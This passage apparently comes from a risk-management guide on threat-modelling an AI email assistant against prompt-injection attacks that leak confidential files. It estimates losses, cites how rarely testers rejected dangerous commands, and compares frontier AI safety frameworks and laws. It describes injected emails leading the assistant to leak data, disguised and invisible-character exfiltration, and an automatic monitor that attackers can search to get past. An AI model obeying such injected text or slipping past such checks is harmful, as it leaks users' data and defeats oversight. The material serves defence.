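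That figure applies only if the first rejected message ends the campaign, for instance because the employee reports it and the company blocks the sender. If the employee only clicks "reject", the outsider can still send all 100 emails, and the employee might approve any one of the harmful replies. Approval then has about the same effect as cutting each campaign from 100 emails to ten. About 6.8% of campaigns still succeed, and the expected loss is $68,000.

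The 90% is probably optimistic as well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If employees at the company being assessed also rejected only 13.6% of dangerous requests, its expected loss would be about $187,000, even if every rejection ended a campaign. At 5%, it would be $206,000.

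The testers were reviewing commands in an environment set up for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them. An employee who knows the supplier and the contract might do much better. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing human approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That check is a learned system, so an attacker can search for actions that get past it. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, the check missed 7% of the attacks in a set that an outside team had designed to defeat it.

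In the same report, users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans that the assistant presents. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most single actions are harmless, but people may read more carefully when a system asks them less often and about something larger. The company could hold for approval only messages that combine confidential material with an outside address, and show the employee the original request next to the reply.

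Attackers can also make a harmful message look routine. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user may miss data hidden in invisible characters. If employees catch 90% of obvious leaks but only 20% of those disguised as ordinary replies, and attackers learn to use the disguise, the expected loss is about $174,000. The company should therefore measure its own approval rate by planting realistic test leaks among the genuine requests, including at the end of a busy day.

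### How AI developers set their thresholds

The developers of the most capable models have to make similar decisions about much larger harms. After a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve of them published safety frameworks, which explain how they intend to identify and limit catastrophic risks. A framework typically names a dangerous capability and the safeguards that a model with that capability must have.

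*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, SaferAI, December 2025) assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). One researcher first scored risk governance, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed the results for consistency.

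Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31% and the others between 4% and 29%. Meta describes specific scenarios and the capabilities that would make them possible. xAI sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. None of the twelve companies publishes the probability or severity of its scenarios.

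The company with the email assistant has a tolerance that combines how often leaks happen with how much they cost. Stelling and colleagues found no framework with a tolerance of this kind. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't state the highest probability of such a harm it would accept. Most of the frameworks define their capability thresholds with phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help is meaningful.

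Thresholds for safeguards are vaguer still. None of the frameworks scored above 10% for quantifying the safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" as an example of such a threshold, but even that would need more detail, such as the number of attempts, the attack methods, the goals and the judge.

Several frameworks also let the developer change its mind. In its framework, xAI says it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks let them consider competitors' practices when judging whether their own safeguards are adequate. If every developer did this, standards could fall across the industry without anyone exceeding a threshold.

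The scores are based on what developers wrote, not on what they do, and a developer can earn credit for a threshold that is far too high. Assessors also disagree. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues gave them 20% and 21%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, so its score of 34% applies to an older version.

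### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", so it doesn't cover a company that only uses an email assistant. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, developers who sign the code commit to modelling each systemic risk (Measure 3.3) and estimating it (Measure 3.4). They must also specify the level of risk they will accept and use it to decide whether to go ahead with a model.

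Jackson and colleagues point out that Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what the state of the art is. One developer might simulate thousands of possible years while another uses a coloured grid, and both could argue that they had complied. Developers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, developers must assess "catastrophic" risks, which are those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This sets a minimum size for the harm, but "plausibly" could mean one chance in ten or one in 10,000. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.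 A developer with a vague framework may therefore face less legal risk than one that promises a specific attack success rate. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents.

### When to reopen the threat model

The participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that new evidence should trigger an update to a risk model, and that a fixed schedule isn't enough. With a yearly review, a company may miss a change in February and then spend December checking a system that has stayed the same. For the email assistant, these events should reopen the threat model:

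| Event | What it puts in doubt | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes the model | The chance of success | Run the old test emails and some fresh ones on both versions |
| The assistant gets a new tool, such as opening web links | The list of attackers and paths | Trace how an outsider could place text there and what the tool could send out |
| The assistant gets a new data source | The cost of a leak and the spread of success rates | Check which files it really needs, then test a sample |
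| Somebody publishes a new attack method | The chance of success | Measure it again with the new method |
| A file leaks, or an employee stops a leak | Possibly every input | Compare what happened with each assumption |
| Attacks become more frequent | The number of campaigns | Recalculate the loss and compare it with $300,000 |

The last event is easy to overlook because the assistant hasn't changed. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled.

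Dates are still useful as a backup, because a developer may update a model without telling anyone. Naver's framework calls for an evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. A company using the assistant could likewise let its estimate expire after six months. After that, it should treat the assistant as untested and, for example, stop it from sending confidential files until somebody repeats the tests.

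Nobody can tell whether an event matters without knowing what the estimate assumed. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording each assumption with the evidence for it and the level of confidence in it. The company's record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | $217,000 a year, or $54,000 to $868,000 for 5 to 80 campaigns |
| Attacker assumed | An outsider who sends 100 emails asking for one file and doesn't adapt to the filter |
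| System | Model version, filter version, tools, mailboxes and folders on the day of the test |
| Tests | 300 emails, one per file, with three leaks confirmed by employees |
| Untested assumptions | 20 campaigns a year, uneven chances of success, $50,000 per leak |
| Left out | Adaptive attackers, stolen weights, mistakes without an attacker |
| Date and expiry | Tested on 1 June, expires on 1 December or at the first event in the list above |
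| Owner | The person who can reopen the estimate and restrict the assistant |

The entry for untested assumptions may be the most useful. It shows a manager that the assistant's pass relied on three guesses, and that the planned test of 30 files would replace one of them.

### Checklist items worth keeping

A checklist still works for safeguards that are either in place or not. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that every agent should, as far as possible, follow some basic practices, such as running actions in a sandbox and asking users to confirm sensitive ones. The company could require all of the following before it lets the assistant send mail:

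- The assistant can't open folders that it doesn't need.
- The program that holds confidential attachments is running, and users can't switch it off.
- The logs record whether an employee's request or an incoming email led to each outgoing message.
- Test copies use invented files and can't send mail outside the test.
- A named person receives reports of rejected messages and can block the sender.
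- The estimate of leak losses is below $300,000 and hasn't expired.

If any item is missing, the assistant shouldn't send mail, however low the estimated loss. Somebody also has to check the actual settings, not just the written policy. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips requests for permission. A company whose policy required approval could have marked that item as present while a quarter of its sessions ran without approval.
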